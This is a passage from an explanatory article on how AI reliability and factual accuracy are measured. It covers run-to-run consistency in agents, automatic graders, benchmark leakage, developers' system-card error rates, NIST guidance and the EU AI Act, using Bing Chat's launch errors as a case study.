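|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
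| Tasks with at least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Tasks with five successes in five runs | 80% | 33% |

The second system would look almost perfect to a team that kept the best of five recordings. Users who ran it once would get a wrong result a fifth of the time and could not know in advance which tasks to avoid.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of variation in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using tools to complete 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made some of the tools fail. They also asked each model how confident it was in its result.

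Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but the combined reliability score improved only slightly. Even recent models often failed on some runs of a task that they completed on others. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. Calibration improved in recent models, but on the general assistant tasks their confidence was no better than before at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it was worse.

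Rabanser and colleagues designed the combined score to be independent of accuracy, so a system that failed every task in the same way would get full marks for consistency. A small gain in the score therefore doesn't mean that users see nearly as many failures as they did two years earlier. The tasks involved taking actions rather than summarising documents, but the case for running each question several times applies to both.

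### Realistic questions, automatic graders and leaked items

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. For a feature like Bing's financial summaries, a failure might be any figure, label or period that the company's financial release does not support. The conditions would cover the kinds of companies and documents users are likely to choose and the ways they might word the request.

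A tester could then draw 299 recent earnings releases at random, ask for a summary of each, and check every figure. If each summary took ten minutes to check, the test would take about 50 hours. It would have to include the search component and any limit on text length as well as the model, because these can also cause errors. Pan and colleagues add that a change to the model, the prompt or a tool may invalidate earlier evidence, so the company would have to repeat at least part of the test after each update.

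Even a well-chosen set of questions is a sample. NIST's AI 800-3 report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, which has a larger margin of error. A system that answers 450 of 500 questions correctly has an accuracy of exactly 90% on that set. Its estimated accuracy on similar questions is also 90%, but with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, assuming the 500 are a random sample of such questions.

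The answer key may also be wrong, and a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when its answer is marked wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was much higher on the 26 tasks than on the full set, and calibration was also better.

Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so most testers use another model as the grader. Moon compared three automatic graders with labels assigned to 240 randomly chosen replies without knowledge of which model had written each one. Two of the graders were language models, and they agreed with the labels 97.1% and 95.4% of the time. The third, a simple program that looked for matching text, agreed only 83.8% of the time, and using it as the grader changed the conclusions of two of the study's planned tests.

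An agreement rate of 97% is good enough for comparing mediocre systems, but it is too low for confirming a very small error rate. Suppose a system gets 1% of its claims wrong, and the grader catches 90% of those errors but also marks 2% of the correct claims as wrong. The measured error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.9%,

and more than two thirds of the reported errors are false alarms. People therefore need to review the claims that the grader rejects, along with a random sample of those it accepts, because the grader will have missed some errors too.

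Test questions also lose their value if they end up in the training data. NIST (2026) has started a voluntary programme that tests models in a closed environment on data their developers have not seen. A simpler solution for company results is to test a model on figures published after its training ended, which it can't have memorised. Thousands of firms publish new figures every quarter.

### What developers publish before release

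AI companies usually publish a system card or model card with each major model. For its GPT-5 card, published in August 2025, OpenAI tested models with web browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5's reasoning version got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. It made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its responses, compared with 22.0% for o3.

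A language model with web access graded the claims. OpenAI reported that this grader agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims and tended to be better at finding errors where they disagreed. That may be true, but OpenAI was judging its own grader. With agreement that low, the large difference between the two models is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Later reports add narrower tests, such as OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2 with missing charts and Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview with missing attachments. In November 2025, Google published results for Gemini 3 Pro that include SimpleQA Verified and FACTS, two benchmarks it developed itself.

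The companies reported these results without stating an error rate above which they would have held the model back. All three have published frameworks that set thresholds for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but not for ordinary factual errors. They may have internal limits. Without a published limit, outsiders can compare a new model with an old one but can't tell whether it met a standard the company set beforehand.

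A pass mark for a general model would be hard to choose, because an error rate acceptable for film recommendations may be far too high for drug doses. Setting one for a single feature, such as summaries of financial reports, is more practical. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from trial to full use, with stricter requirements when no person reviews its output. They also warn that developers could game such scores or use them to justify releasing a product too early.

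### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

NIST's guidance is voluntary. In its general risk framework, NIST asks organisations to document a system's knowledge limits and to show that it is valid and reliable before deployment. In its generative AI profile, published in July 2024, more than a year after Bing Chat's launch, NIST advises them not to extrapolate a system's performance from narrow or unsystematic assessments, and to verify the sources and citations in the system's output before deployment, according to the copy on myctrl.tools. Microsoft's demonstration would have been a narrow assessment of this kind if anyone had treated it as a test. Verifying the sources, as the profile recommends, would have exposed the errors about Gap.

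In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance on choosing objectives for benchmarks, running the tests and reporting the results. In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton pointed to a growing number of field reports of agents performing worse in deployment than on benchmarks. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* introduced a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own goals.

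Neither announcement mentions a minimum accuracy, and a method that each organisation adapts to its own goals could hardly set one minimum for all of them. Under the general framework, each organisation also decides how much risk to accept. NIST's 2025 *Outline* of a proposed testing standard puts specific methods in an appendix because they vary so much and some are immature.

The EU AI Act is binding, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold either. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to measure it. High-risk uses under the Act include recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring. A general chatbot that summarises a retailer's results would not normally count as high-risk.

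Even for high-risk systems, the choice of metric matters a good deal. A provider could truthfully state an accuracy of 98% per figure for a system that makes at least one error in 18% of its ten-figure tables. The Act also directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make such statements easier to compare.

### Testing in public

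A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft wrote that it had to develop the new Bing in public because "this can't be done solely in the lab". Ribas wrote soon afterwards that Microsoft had learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months in the lab.

Public use revealed problems that testers could easily have missed. The preview had users in more than 169 countries, and some talked to Bing for two hours at a time. Microsoft found that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repeat itself or respond in an unsuitable tone, so the company limited session length. It also found that people were using the chatbot for social entertainment, which it had not fully expected and so could not fully test in advance.

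Finding the errors about Gap, by contrast, did not require public feedback, and the demonstration took place before the public preview could have provided any. Microsoft had chosen the question and the document, and anyone could check the summary against the document. If half of Bing's summaries of earnings releases contained an error, a test on ten releases would have had a 99.9% chance of exposing at least one. At an error rate of 26%, the chance would still have been 95%.

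User ratings are also a poor way to find factual errors, because people can't mark down an error they haven't noticed. Suppose users approve of 75% of answers when they notice no error, and never approve when they notice one. Microsoft's 71% thumbs-up rate would then mean that users noticed errors in about 5% of answers. That rate is consistent with about 11% of answers being faulty if users notice half of the faulty ones, or about 53% if they notice only a tenth.

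According to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to slow down adding its technology to Bing, because a model without enough further training could give users strange responses. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Journal that the warning also covered inaccurate answers. A Microsoft spokesperson told TheWrap that the company "doesn't comment on rumors or speculation", and OpenAI did not immediately respond. The report is plausible, but neither company confirmed it in TheWrap's article.

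A company could measure the error rate during a public preview by checking answers instead of relying on users' ratings. With users' permission, it could draw a random sample of conversations, have trained reviewers compare each answer with its sources, and publish the number of answers checked and the number of errors. This would combine the variety of real use with the careful checking of a laboratory test. Microsoft's review of the first week gave the share of thumbs-up ratings but no such counts.
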